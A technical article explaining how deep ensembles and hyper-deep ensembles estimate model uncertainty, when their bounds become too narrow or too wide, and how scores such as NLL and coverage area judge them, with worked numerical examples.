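# Deep ensembles and hyper-deep ensembles as uncertainty estimators: when their bounds are too narrow or too wide

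## Two kinds of uncertainty and what good bounds look like

An ordinary neural network returns a number with no indication of how far to trust it. Deep ensembles and hyper-deep ensembles add an estimate of uncertainty. A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that have the same design and training data but start training from different random weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their spread, the standard deviation of the outputs at a given input, is an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. In a hyper-deep ensemble, the members (the individual networks) also differ in training settings, such as the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

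Deep ensembles and hyper-deep ensembles can both give bounds that are too narrow or too wide. In *NOMU*, Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022) tested several uncertainty estimators on problems with very few data points. Both kinds of ensemble sometimes gave almost no uncertainty far from any data, and sometimes gave substantial uncertainty at training points. Hyper-deep ensembles did much worse than deep ensembles in these tests, although they had done better in their inventors' experiments. To judge these results, we first need to know what correct uncertainty would look like.

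Picture a curve over the interval from −1 to 1. Someone measures its height at eight places, without error, and trains a network on the eight pairs. The network's output is a smooth line through eight dots. Between the dots the line is a guess, and around it one shades a band, the bounds, whose edges lie at

f̂(x) ± c · σ̂(x)

where f̂(x) is the prediction at input x, σ̂(x) is the estimated uncertainty there (for an ensemble, the spread), and c is a calibration factor, a single number that sets the width of the whole band. Intuition suggests that the band should pinch shut at each dot, open up in the gaps and grow wide past the outermost dots. Most of that intuition survives a closer look, though some of it rests on assumptions about the curve.

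### Model uncertainty and data noise

Suppose that each measured outcome y is the height of the true function plus a random disturbance, y = f(x) + ε. A prediction of y can then go wrong because f is still partly unknown, or because ε is random. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, concerns f, and more data would reduce it. Data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, concerns ε, and would remain even if one knew f perfectly. If f and ε are independent, the variances add:

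variance of y at x = σ_f²(x) + σ_n²(x)

with σ_f for the standard deviation due to model uncertainty and σ_n for that of the noise. With σ_f = 0.3 and σ_n = 0.4, for instance, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. Unlimited data would bring that down to 0.4 and no further. Anyone choosing where to measure next therefore wants σ_f on its own, since a large total may consist of noise that no measurement can remove.

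An estimate of data noise is a poor substitute for an estimate of model uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues trained a network on noise-free samples of a standard test curve, with a second output to estimate the data noise. That output was correctly close to zero everywhere, including in a region without data where the prediction was far from the truth. Multiplying it by five did not help, because the resulting band was almost equally wide at the training points and far from them.

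The division is less absolute than the formula makes it seem. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the corresponding split for classifiers a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either kind depending on the model and the features it uses. For example, if a model predicts house prices from floor area alone, the price difference between a good street and a bad one is noise. If the address is added to the inputs, the model can learn much of that difference. The eight-point picture avoids this difficulty because it has no noise, so the whole width of the band is model uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues chose it for that reason. They argued that earlier tests had often used data dominated by noise, which can hide a bad estimate of σ_f.

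### Priors, posteriors and one observation

Bayesian statistics gives model uncertainty an exact meaning but requires an extra assumption, the prior, which is a probability distribution over the functions that might be the true one. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior. Model uncertainty at x is the posterior standard deviation of f(x), and a 95% credible bound is an interval that contains f(x) with posterior probability 95%. If the posterior at x is Gaussian, the prediction plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations gives such an interval. Without data noise, it is also an interval for the outcome y.

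As Gillis and Trappenberg note, nobody can compute the posterior exactly for any but the simplest neural networks. With a Gaussian process one can. This is a distribution over functions in which the heights at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, and a function called the kernel fixes how strongly the heights at two inputs go together. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = κ · exp(−(x − x′)² / h²)

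where κ is the variance of f(x) before any data and h sets how quickly the connection fades with distance. After one measurement, at x₁, the posterior variance at any x is

σ_f²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ_n²)

The subtracted term is how much the measurement reduces the variance of f(x). With κ and h set to 1 and no noise, the variance is 1 − exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between x and x₁. It is zero at the measured point. The standard deviation is 0.14 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at 0.5, and 0.93 at 1, and by a distance of 2 it is almost back to its prior value of 1. Bounds derived from this prior therefore pinch at the measured point and bulge away from it, as in the picture.

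The formula does not contain the measured height y, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, the width of the band depends only on where the measurements lie. Each further measurement subtracts a non-negative quantity, so new data can narrow the band but cannot widen it.

### Five requirements and their standing

Heiss and colleagues list five requirements that they think every estimate of model uncertainty should meet. They wrote the list to design their own method, NOMU, a network with a separate output for model uncertainty. Each requirement is therefore only as convincing as the argument for it, and some of the arguments are considerably stronger than others.

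Uncertainty bounds must have non-negative width, meaning that the upper bound never falls below the prediction and the lower bound never rises above it. Any standard deviation meets this requirement by definition, and so does every established method that Heiss and colleagues knew of.

If y equals f(x) exactly, observing y determines f(x), so the exact posterior has zero width at noise-free training points. This can be proved for any prior that allows at least one function through all the training points, even if the prior is badly wrong in every other respect. The usual Gaussian prior on the weights satisfies this condition for a network with many more weights than data points. A band that stays wide at a point known to be noise-free is therefore too wide under any such prior, although in practice a width of nearly zero is good enough.

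The theorem assumes there is no noise, and its conclusion is false when the noise is heavy. In the earlier Gaussian process example, with one measurement and κ = 1, noise makes the variance at the measured point σ_n² / (1 + σ_n²). The model uncertainty there is the square root of this, which is just under 0.1 for a noise level σ_n of 0.1. For a noise level of 3 it is 0.95, hardly less than the 1 before the measurement, because a single reading that noisy carries almost no information. A hundred such readings at the same place would reduce it to 0.29. Under heavy noise, a band that shrank to zero width at every training point would therefore be overconfident.

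Heiss and colleagues proved that a Gaussian process's model uncertainty at a training point never exceeds the noise level there, whatever that level is, provided it is known. The proof is by induction. The inequality is easy to check for one point, and each added point can only lower the variance. They believe the inequality extends to most reasonable priors, since even a flat prior with a single observation gives exact equality, but they do not prove this. The inequality is informative when the noise is small, but it rules out nothing when, for example, the noise level is 3 and the prior standard deviation is 1.

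Expecting bounds to widen farther from the data relies on a judgement about what functions are usually like. This expectation holds for the Gaussian process above, but it would fail for a prior under which every function repeats with period 1, because a noise-free reading at 0 would also fix the values at 1, 2 and 3. "Farther" is also hard to define. Heiss and colleagues reject the distance to the nearest training point, because predictions should be more certain at a location with data on all sides than at one with data on a single side. They also reject the distance to the region that the data enclose, because that would give zero uncertainty in a large gap in the middle. They deliberately left the requirement vague to capture what most reasonable priors share. Calling bounds overconfident far from the data therefore always requires some assumption about the function, even when the overconfidence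 looks obvious on a plot.

A learned notion of distance should give more weight to features that proved useful for prediction when measuring how far a new input is from the training inputs. For a network that reads facial expressions, a photograph with a new background colour may differ from a training image in nearly every pixel and still warrant little uncertainty, while a small change around the mouth may warrant a lot. Heiss and colleagues also describe a function of two inputs that jumps from −1 to 1 as the first input crosses zero and doesn't depend on the second, with training points on a regular four-by-four grid. A Gaussian process with a fixed, symmetric kernel has the same uncertainty when the two inputs are swapped, even though it is clear from the data that only the first matters.

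Bayesian reasoning does not require this property. The exact posterior of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel lacks it. Heiss and colleagues point out that the exact posterior of a Bayesian neural network (one with a prior over its weights) also lacks it as the layers become infinitely wide. They consider the property desirable when nobody can say in advance which features are important, but concede that not every application needs it.

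Researchers largely agree that the width of the model-uncertainty bounds should shrink to zero as data accumulate. This applies in the limit of infinitely many training points, and only at inputs that the data source can produce; a region that never yields data can stay uncertain forever. It also requires a prior that relates the function's values at neighbouring inputs, because otherwise a thousand measurements near x would give no information about f(x). The width doesn't have to shrink with every new point. Heiss and colleagues describe a region where the data fit a straight line until one more point shows that the function is much rougher there than expected. An estimator that learns its measure of distance should then become less certain around the new point. When the noise level is unknown, a new outcome far from its neighbours can also increase model uncertainty by raising the noise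 estimate.

### Too narrow or too wide, compared with what

When the experimenter has chosen the true function, one can check directly whether the curve stays inside the band. But this tests only one function at a time, and a band can be exactly right for its prior and still miss a curve that the prior made improbable. In the plots of Heiss and colleagues, the Gaussian process had trouble enclosing functions that did not resemble the smooth curves its kernel favours. In other runs, the curve suited the kernel but the eight points happened to be misleading.

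Another standard is to compare the bounds with a reference posterior. For small problems, a neural network's exact posterior can be approximated by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the right distribution if it runs long enough. Gillis and Trappenberg describe such long runs as the gold standard and report that approximations needing less computation often differ from them substantially. Under this comparison, a band narrower than the reference is too narrow even if it contains the true curve. A poor choice of prior for the reference makes this judgment less reliable.

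On real data there is usually neither a known function nor a reference posterior, so the bounds can only be judged by observed coverage, the fraction of new outcomes that fall inside them. A nominal 95% interval that contains 80% of new outcomes is too narrow on average. Even 95% coverage overall is compatible with 100% near the data and 60% where data are sparse, which is usually where an uncertainty estimate is most needed. With noisy data, the bounds must also include σ_n for coverage to be meaningful, so good coverage may reflect a good estimate of the noise and reveal little about σ_f.

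The standards coincide when one draws many test functions at random from a prior, runs the estimator on a few points from each, and averages the negative log-likelihood, a score explained below. Heiss and colleagues proved that this average converges, up to a constant shared by all estimators, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance from the exact posterior. One can therefore rank estimators by how close they are to the exact posterior, even though nobody can compute it.

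### The scores

Coverage is the share of test points inside the bounds or on their edge, and mean width is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds. Neither is very informative alone, because a wide enough band covers everything. Heiss and colleagues combine them by raising c from zero until the band covers every test point and plotting mean width against coverage. Their score is the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better. They include the width at uncovered points, which slightly favours bounds that are narrow in the wrong place. Excluding those points would have made the score jump with tiny changes in c.

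The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the average over test points of

(y − f̂(x))² / (2c²σ̂²(x)) + ln(c · σ̂(x))

plus a constant. Its first part becomes very large when the error is many times the stated uncertainty. The second grows slowly with the uncertainty itself, so needless width also costs something. Lower values are better. Heiss and colleagues often report the lowest NLL that any choice of c can reach.

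Suppose a model makes errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 at four test points, and three estimators give different spreads for the same predictions. The first gives spreads of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, each half the error. The second gives 0.1875 everywhere. The third reverses the first estimator's spreads, giving 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. All three have the same mean width when c = 1. The NLL values leave out the constant.

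| Spread | Coverage at c = 1 | Mean width at c = 1 | c for full coverage | Mean width at full coverage | Area under the curve | NLL at c = 1 | Lowest NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the error | 0% | 0.38 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.04 | −0.76 |
| Constant | 25% | 0.38 | 4.3 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 | −0.27 |
| Backwards | 50% | 0.38 | 16 | 6.00 | 1.99 | 32.18 | 0.66 |

The backwards estimator ranks first on coverage at c = 1 but last by a huge margin on NLL. Nearly all of that margin comes from the one point where the error is sixteen times the spread. The area separates the backwards spreads from the rest, but it does not separate the constant spread from the one that follows the errors. By definition, the area equals twice the mean spread times the mean ratio of error to spread, which is the same for a constant spread as for one proportional to the errors. If errors scale with the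 posterior standard deviation, a band of constant width will therefore tie on average with the correct band. A good area is weak evidence that an estimator puts its uncertainty in the right places, and NLL is better evidence.

Classifiers output class probabilities, so they need a different measure. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. If a classifier is 90% confident on a hundred images and gets 80 right, and 60% confident on another hundred and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the error is 0.05. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on bin size, and that a method "may be well calibrated yet uninformative". For example, a classifier that is 70% confident about every image and right 70% of the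 time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find its mistakes. NLL, which also has a version for classifiers, depends on both calibration and sharpness.

### Errors of scale and errors of shape

The spreads at half the error are wrong only in scale. They are all too small by the same factor, so setting c to 2 corrects them. The backwards spreads have the wrong shape, and no value of c can correct them, because a band wide enough for the last point is far too wide at the first. Heiss and colleagues make the same distinction between relative uncertainty, meaning how much more uncertain one input is than another, and absolute uncertainty. They treat the two as almost independent problems and study only the relative one.

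Letting c vary is reasonable because a wrong c amounts to a wrong guess about how large the function's variations are, which nobody usually knows beforehand. In the noise-free Gaussian process, for example, multiplying the prior variance κ by four doubles the width of the band everywhere and changes nothing else. The requirements on width at and away from the data concern the band's shape, so any c above zero gives the same result. The requirement that the width vanish does depend on scale, because a c that grew fast enough as data were added could keep the width from shrinking to zero.

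An estimator can sometimes achieve the lowest NLL even if its bounds have the same width everywhere. Heiss and colleagues tested a trivial estimator of this kind. With inputs of one, two or five dimensions, at least one serious method matched or beat it, but in 10 and 20 dimensions it tied for first place with the Gaussian process. The test points were drawn uniformly from the whole input space, and in so many dimensions hardly any of them lay near a training point, so high uncertainty everywhere was about right. When the inputs lay close to a five-dimensional plane within the larger space, the constant-width estimator fell behind again. Uniform test points in many dimensions can therefore show whether an estimator is cautious far from the training data, but they show almost nothing about whether its bounds narrow near that data.

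The lowest NLL is also optimistic, because finding the best c requires the test outcomes that a user would be trying to predict. In practice, the user has to set c on data held back from training, and with only eight points, few can be held back.

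## How the two kinds of ensemble are built and read

The ensemble supplies the prediction f̂(x) and the spread σ̂(x) in the band f̂(x) ± c · σ̂(x), and the user sets only c. The two methods differ in how they train and choose the ensemble's members.

### Training one member

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the deep ensemble as an easier alternative to Bayesian neural networks. For regression, they give each network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which is the network's estimate of the data noise at x. A smooth transformation keeps the variance positive, and a small added constant, such as 0.000001, keeps it away from zero.

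Training minimises the Gaussian NLL. For one training point (x, y), that is

½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

plus a constant. This is the score from the previous section, with the network's own noise estimate in place of c · σ̂(x). It is a proper scoring rule, which means that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution of outcomes.

For an error of a given size, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. On noisy data, the variance output therefore tends towards the typical squared error around x. If the data are noise-free and the network fits them exactly, the best variance is zero, and each tenfold cut in σ² lowers the loss by 1.15 until the added constant prevents any further decrease. This explains the near-zero noise output in the test by Heiss and colleagues. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that fitting the mean and variance together might overfit.

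The predicted variance also affects how much each point influences the fitted mean. The slope of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − y) / σ². Two points with the same error of 0.5 but predicted variances of 0.01 and 1 have slopes of 50 and 0.5, so the first has a hundred times the influence. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that training can do little to improve poorly fitted regions, because a large predicted variance there shrinks the correction. Reweighted versions of the loss counteract this.

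The original recipe has one optional step, adversarial training. Each network trains on every input and on a shifted copy with the same outcome. The shift moves each coordinate by 1% of its range in the direction that would raise the loss. This smooths the predictions around the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it helped on some data sets and mattered less as they added members.

### From five networks to one band

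A deep ensemble consists of M networks, five by default, each trained from its own random starting weights and with the data in its own random order. The networks do not interact, so they can train in parallel.

Every member trains on the full data set. Many older ensembles instead use bagging, in which each member trains on a random sample of the points, drawn with replacement. For a large data set, each sample contains about 63% of the distinct points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bagging and got worse results. Bagging would also be awkward for noise-free data, because members could disagree at training points just because some of them never saw those points. With eight points, a sample would contain 5.25 distinct points on average, so each member would miss about a third of the data. Without bagging, all the disagreement comes from the starting weights and the order of the data,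 and nothing in the training method controls how large it should be.

To combine the members, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat them as an equally weighted mixture of Gaussian distributions. The mean of the mixture is the average of the members' means, μ*(x). Its variance is the average of σ_m²(x) + μ_m²(x) over the members, minus μ*²(x), which one can rearrange as

variance of y at x = (1/M) Σ σ_m²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μ_m(x) − μ*(x))²

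The first term, the mean of the members' noise variances, estimates the data noise. The second is the variance of the members' means, and its square root is the spread.

If five members predict means of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8 at some input, their average is 1.0. The squared deviations add up to 0.10, so the variance of the means is 0.02 and their standard deviation is 0.141. With c = 2, the bounds for the true function lie two of these standard deviations either side of the average, from 0.717 to 1.283. Bounds for a new outcome also include the noise. If each member predicts a noise variance of 0.04, the total variance is 0.06 and the total standard deviation is 0.245, so these bounds run from 0.510 to 1.490.

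Hoffmann and Elster (2021) point out in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* that inferring the underlying curve requires only the variance of the means, while predicting a future observation requires both terms. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues scored their method on observed outcomes and so tested the total, whereas Heiss and colleagues tested the spread alone. In the example, halving the spread would lower the total standard deviation by only 13%, from 0.245 to 0.212.

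Five members give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If their predictions at x were independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the spread would lie between 0.38 and 1.38 times the distribution's standard deviation in 90% of cases. With 20 members, the range would be 0.71 to 1.23. This error varies across the input space, so it is an error of shape, and no single c can correct it. Some software divides by M − 1 instead of M, which multiplies the spread of five members by 1.12 everywhere, and a change in c can absorb that.

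When M = 5, no member can lie more than two spreads from the average, so bounds at c = 2 always enclose all five predictions, whatever the true function is. Reading these bounds as roughly 95% credible bounds also requires assuming that the members resemble draws from the posterior. Hoffmann and Elster show that this amounts to replacing the posterior over the network's weights with M equal point masses, one at each trained network, which leaves out every other setting of the weights that fits the data nearly as well. They call this approximation crude and note that it can considerably understate model uncertainty.

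### The hyper-deep algorithm

Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, wanted a second source of disagreement besides the starting weights. They picture all the networks one could train as a grid, with training settings along the horizontal axis and random starts along the vertical one. A deep ensemble is a column, because the settings are the same and the starts differ. A row holds the start fixed and varies the settings. A hyper-deep ensemble may draw its members from anywhere in a block of the grid. The algorithm has four steps:

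1. Train a number of networks with randomly drawn settings.
2. From these, select up to K networks that work well together on validation data, meaning data held back from training.
3. Retrain each selected setting from K different random starts.
4. Apply the same selection rule to the retrained networks to get the final ensemble.

Wenzel and colleagues mainly varied the strength of the weight penalty and the dropout rate, which is the fraction of units that training switches off at random. In their smaller experiments, the penalty ranged from 0.001 to 1,000. Many draws from such a wide range produce poor networks, because a very strong penalty makes the output nearly constant. Averaging all the networks from the search would therefore make little sense.

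Suppose the search has 50 trials and the final ensemble has five members. For a hyper-deep ensemble, training five settings from five starts each gives 25 networks. The search has already trained five of these, so 20 are new and the total is 70. Training all 50 settings from five starts each would bring the total to 250. A deep ensemble that uses the best setting from the same search needs only four more networks, for a total of 54. The search therefore accounts for most of the training, and careful users of deep ensembles often run one anyway. At prediction time, both ensembles run at most five distinct networks.

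Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether retraining helped, by using all 70 runs for the random search and selecting once. The full algorithm did slightly better, but they did not consider the difference substantial and suggested that users could skip retraining if the search was large enough. Without retraining, the networks still usually differ in both their starting weights and their settings.

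In Hoffmann and Elster's Bayesian interpretation, training with a weight penalty of strength λ finds a local maximum of the posterior under a Gaussian prior on the weights with variance 1/λ. All members of a deep ensemble then share one prior, while a hyper-deep ensemble combines networks trained under several. Its spread therefore also reflects differences between the priors, which might be an advantage when the right prior is unknown. But a strongly penalised network may not fit its own training points, so the members' predictions can differ there even when the data are noise-free and the correct values are known.

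### What the selection rule rewards

The selection rule comes from a 2004 method by Caruana and colleagues and builds a list of networks one at a time. At each step, it computes the validation score that the averaged prediction would have with each candidate added, including networks already on the list, and adds the one that gives the best score. It stops when the list contains the desired number of distinct networks, or earlier if no addition improves the score.

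For example, suppose there is one validation point, where network A predicts 0.2 too much, B 0.3 too much and C 0.4 too little, and the score is the squared error of the average. A is chosen first because it has the smallest error. Adding B would raise the absolute error from 0.2 to 0.25, but adding C lowers it to 0.1, so C is chosen next even though it is the worst network on its own. Adding A again makes the average exactly right. No further addition can help, so the procedure ends with the list A, C, A.

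The rule favours networks whose errors cancel. Taking the two best networks would have given A and B, with an error of 0.25. In the image experiments of Wenzel and colleagues, this greedy rule also gave more accurate ensembles than picking the individually best networks. But in the example, the rule made the spread a worse guide to the error while improving the prediction. The chosen ensemble has a spread of 0.28 at a point where its average has no error, while A and B together would have had a spread of 0.05.

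Choosing a network repeatedly gives it more weight, so here A has a weight of two thirds and C one third. *Q(D)O-ES* (2023) formally describes the selection as a search over collections in which a network may occur several times. *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML* (2023) adds that the process tends to give most candidates zero weight, although nobody seems to have proved that it must.

The weights change the bounds too. In the earlier example with five members, suppose the network that predicts 1.0 appears six times and the others once each. The average is still 1.0, but the variance falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the spread from 0.141 to 0.100. At c = 2, the bounds narrow to 0.8 and 1.2. Someone who computes the spread from only the distinct networks would get the wider band.

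In the extreme case, the list contains a single network and the spread is zero at every input. If the score is the squared error on one validation point, this happens whenever all candidates err in the same direction, because adding any of them to the best one cannot reduce the error. This is much less likely with more validation points.

Wenzel and colleagues wrote the algorithm for classification, so anyone who uses it for regression has to choose a score. If that score is the Gaussian NLL of the whole ensemble, a wide spread at an accurately predicted point worsens it. But the selection still depends only on predictions at the validation inputs, so two ensembles that make the same predictions there get the same score, however much their spreads differ in a gap or beyond the edge of the data.

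The algorithm can select a deep ensemble, which is a whole column of the grid, but a hyper-deep ensemble is still not guaranteed to do at least as well as a deep ensemble. The greedy rule never removes a network once it is on the list, so it can miss the best combination. The best combination on the validation data also may not be the best on new data.

The risk of overfitting to the validation data is greatest when the validation set is small. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) describes ensembles selected with 200 validation images. The selection at first maximised accuracy. Each image was worth half a percentage point, so the choice of network to add depended on single images, and several ensembles often tied. All the paper's ensembling approaches lost more performance between validation and test data than would be expected from single networks. Switching from accuracy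 to cross-entropy, the NLL for classifiers, removed the ties, and drawing a random subset of the images at each step reduced the influence of any one image.

 

*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* reports that Caruana and colleagues found that allowing repeated selection reduced overfitting. *Regularized Neural Ensemblers* (2024) still treats overfitting to the validation set as a central risk of selecting ensembles after training, and counters it by randomly dropping candidates while learning how to weight them. For their smaller networks, Wenzel and colleagues held back a fifth of a large image collection. With only eight data points, a fifth would be one or two points, which is close to the example with A, B and C.

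### A cheaper variant

Wenzel and colleagues also designed the hyper-batch ensemble, which needs only one training run. It builds on the batch ensemble, in which all members share one large weight matrix per layer and each member rescales it with its own two short vectors. The hyper-batch version adds a second shared matrix whose contribution depends on the member's training settings. Training alternates between updating the weights on the training data and adjusting each member's range of settings on validation data, with an extra term that keeps the ranges from collapsing to a point. This takes about twice the memory and training time of a batch ensemble, but much less than training separate networks. Sharing weights may limit how much the members' predictions differ. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that the members of a batch ensemble compute nearly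 the same function, in which case their disagreement reveals little about model uncertainty.

### Classification: averaged probabilities instead of bounds

A classifier returns a probability for each class rather than a curve with an uncertainty band. Each member of a deep ensemble trains on cross-entropy, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' class probabilities. With two classes, if one member gives a class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5, the ensemble's probability is 0.745. Averaging the raw scores from which the networks compute their probabilities would instead give 0.91.

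The usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. With two classes, it is zero when one class is certain and one bit when both are equally likely. Like the total variance in regression, it combines uncertainty within members and disagreement between them. An even split can mean that every member assigns the two classes similar probabilities or that members confidently predict different classes. Subtracting the members' average entropy from the total leaves the mutual information, which measures disagreement and corresponds to the variance of the means in regression. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each member's probabilities to the average. This sum equals the mutual information times the number of members.

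The table shows four ensembles of two members each, with all quantities in bits.

| Probability of the first class, by member | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | Mean pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.97 |

In the second row, the members favour different classes, yet the mutual information is only 0.03. Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that mutual information understates model uncertainty when the members' probabilities are spread out but distinct, as they are here. The value may seem too low if one cares about which class each member chooses, but less so if one cares about the probabilities, which differ only modestly. The last column averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of members, including each member with itself.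 This average responds more strongly to disagreement but has no upper limit, so one member that gives a class almost no probability can dominate it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative, avoids this problem because it is bounded, but it is somewhat less sensitive.

Wenzel and colleagues used a coarser measure, the share of images on which two members choose different classes, averaged over all pairs and divided by the error rate. Without the division, networks that guessed at random would look ideal. For a small image network on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the measure was 1.18 for a deep ensemble and 1.32 for a hyper-deep one. The hyper-deep ensemble also made fewer errors, so part of that gap may come from the division. The hyper-batch ensemble scored only 0.16 with the small network, but 1.00 with a larger one, compared with 1.09 for the hyper-deep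 ensemble.

Disagreement of any kind among ensemble members may not match how unfamiliar an input is. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then gave it letters, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

Selecting members by validation NLL does not directly correct such agreement, because a classifier ensemble's NLL depends only on its members' averaged probabilities. All four ensembles in the table would get the same NLL on that image, whether their members agreed completely or were nearly certain of different classes.

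## What theory says about where members agree and disagree

The spread of a deep ensemble is a by-product of random initialization and gradient descent. Solving a small model by hand shows where the spread matches model uncertainty and where it does not.

### A model with two weights

If a model f(x) = w₁x + w₂x² is trained on a single noise-free point, (1, 1), its squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the point. The line f(x) = x and the parabola f(x) = x² both fit, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the parabola gives 9.

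Each member starts from weights a₁ and a₂, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The loss has the same slope with respect to both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts. Full training brings their sum to 1 and leaves their difference at a₁ − a₂. The trained member is

f(x) = (x + x²)/2 + (a₁ − a₂)(x − x²)/2

All members share the first part. The difference a₁ − a₂ has a standard deviation of √2 · s, so with many members the spread is

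σ̂(x) = s · |x − x²| / √2

This is zero at x = 1, as it should be, and 4.24s at x = 3. It is also zero at x = 0, where there is no data, because every function in the model passes through the origin. If the true function does not, the members all make the same error there, and adding more members would not reveal it.

The spread equals the exact posterior standard deviation if the prior is the distribution of the starting weights. Under that prior, the sum and the difference of the weights are independent, so a measurement that fixes the sum gives no information about the difference. Gradient descent also fixes the sum and leaves the difference at its starting value.

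### Early stopping and weight penalties

This agreement with the posterior depends on training to the end without a penalty. If training stops when each member's error at x = 1 has shrunk to a tenth of its starting value, the average prediction there is 0.9 instead of 1. The untrained predictions at x = 1 have a standard deviation of 1.41s, so a spread of 0.14s remains even though the value at that point is known. At x = 3, the spread is almost the same as after full training.

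If we add a weight penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂²), with any λ above zero, the loss has a single lowest point, at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ), and every member reaches it when trained to the end again. The members are then identical, so their spread is zero everywhere. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) notes the same effect in models that are linear in their weights: when the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one minimum, the starting weights are irrelevant. Penalizing each member's distance from its own starting weights instead would preserve the differences between members.

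How soon the spread disappears depends on λ. With λ = 0.001, the error in the sum of the weights shrinks about 2,000 times as fast as the difference between them. If training stops as soon as the fit looks finished, nearly all the disagreement from the random starts remains. The spread of a lightly penalised ensemble can therefore depend heavily on training time, even when its fit to the data no longer does.

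A hyper-deep ensemble can also mix two penalties. If one fully trained member has λ just above zero and another has λ = 2, they learn (x + x²)/2 and (x + x²)/4, respectively. At the training point, x = 1, they predict 1 and 0.5, a spread of 0.25. At x = −1 both predict 0, although the line y = x and the parabola y = x², which both fit the data perfectly, give −1 and 1 there.

| Ensemble | Spread at x = −1 | At x = 0 | At x = 1 (training point) | At x = 3 |
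|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts, full training | 1.41s | 0 | 0 | 4.24s |
| Random starts, a tenth of the error left | 1.41s | 0 | 0.14s | 4.33s |
| Random starts, one shared penalty, full training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties near 0 and 2, full training | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

In the ensemble with mixed penalties, the members disagree at a point where the answer is known and all agree at a point where it is unknown. A calibration factor can't correct this, because it multiplies the spread, which is zero at the unknown point. The spread is |x + x²|/8, a third of the absolute value of the average prediction at every x. A stronger penalty pulls the whole curve towards zero, so the members disagree most where the curve is far from zero, regardless of where the data are.

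Unlike this model, a real network with hidden layers can have a penalised loss with many minima, so members with the same penalty can still learn different functions. Its features also change during training, whereas x and x² stay fixed. The selection step of a hyper-deep ensemble might also reject the member with λ = 2, or choose several weakly penalised members that still differ because of their initial weights. The example proves that mixing penalties can cause both failures, but it doesn't show how often.

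### The spread of a very wide network

Much of the reasoning also applies to very wide networks. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that as a network's hidden layers grow wider, its training approaches that of its linear approximation around the starting weights. In that approximation, each weight multiplies a fixed function of the input, as w₁ multiplies x and w₂ multiplies x².

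Two kernels then determine the spread. The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at another. It is the sum, over all weights, of the output's slope with respect to each weight at x times the same slope at x′. The kernel at initialisation, K(x, x′), is the covariance between the untrained outputs at x and x′ across random starts. In the limit of infinite width, neither kernel depends on the particular start, and Θ stays constant during training.

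With one training point (x₁, y₁), squared error and no penalty, a fully trained member is

f(x) = f₀(x) + q(x) · (y₁ − f₀(x₁)), where q(x) = Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁)

Here f₀ is the function that the network computed before training. Training corrects its error at x₁ and passes a share q(x) of the correction on to x. The variance over random starts follows directly:

σ̂²(x) = K(x, x) − 2q(x)K(x, x₁) + q(x)²K(x₁, x₁)

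At the training point, q is 1 and the three terms cancel. At an input where both kernels have faded to zero, the full starting variance K(x, x) remains. For N training inputs, written together as X, q becomes a row of N numbers, Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹, and the formula becomes

σ̂²(x) = K(x, x) − 2q(x)K(X, x) + q(x)K(X, X)q(x)ᵀ

At each training input, q has a 1 in that input's place and zeros elsewhere, so every member fits every training outcome exactly. If the members of a wide deep ensemble disagree substantially at noise-free training points, the ensemble must have departed from these conditions, for example through a penalty or unfinished training. The formula does not include the measured outcomes, so the band's width depends only on where the data lie, as with a Gaussian process whose kernel is fixed.

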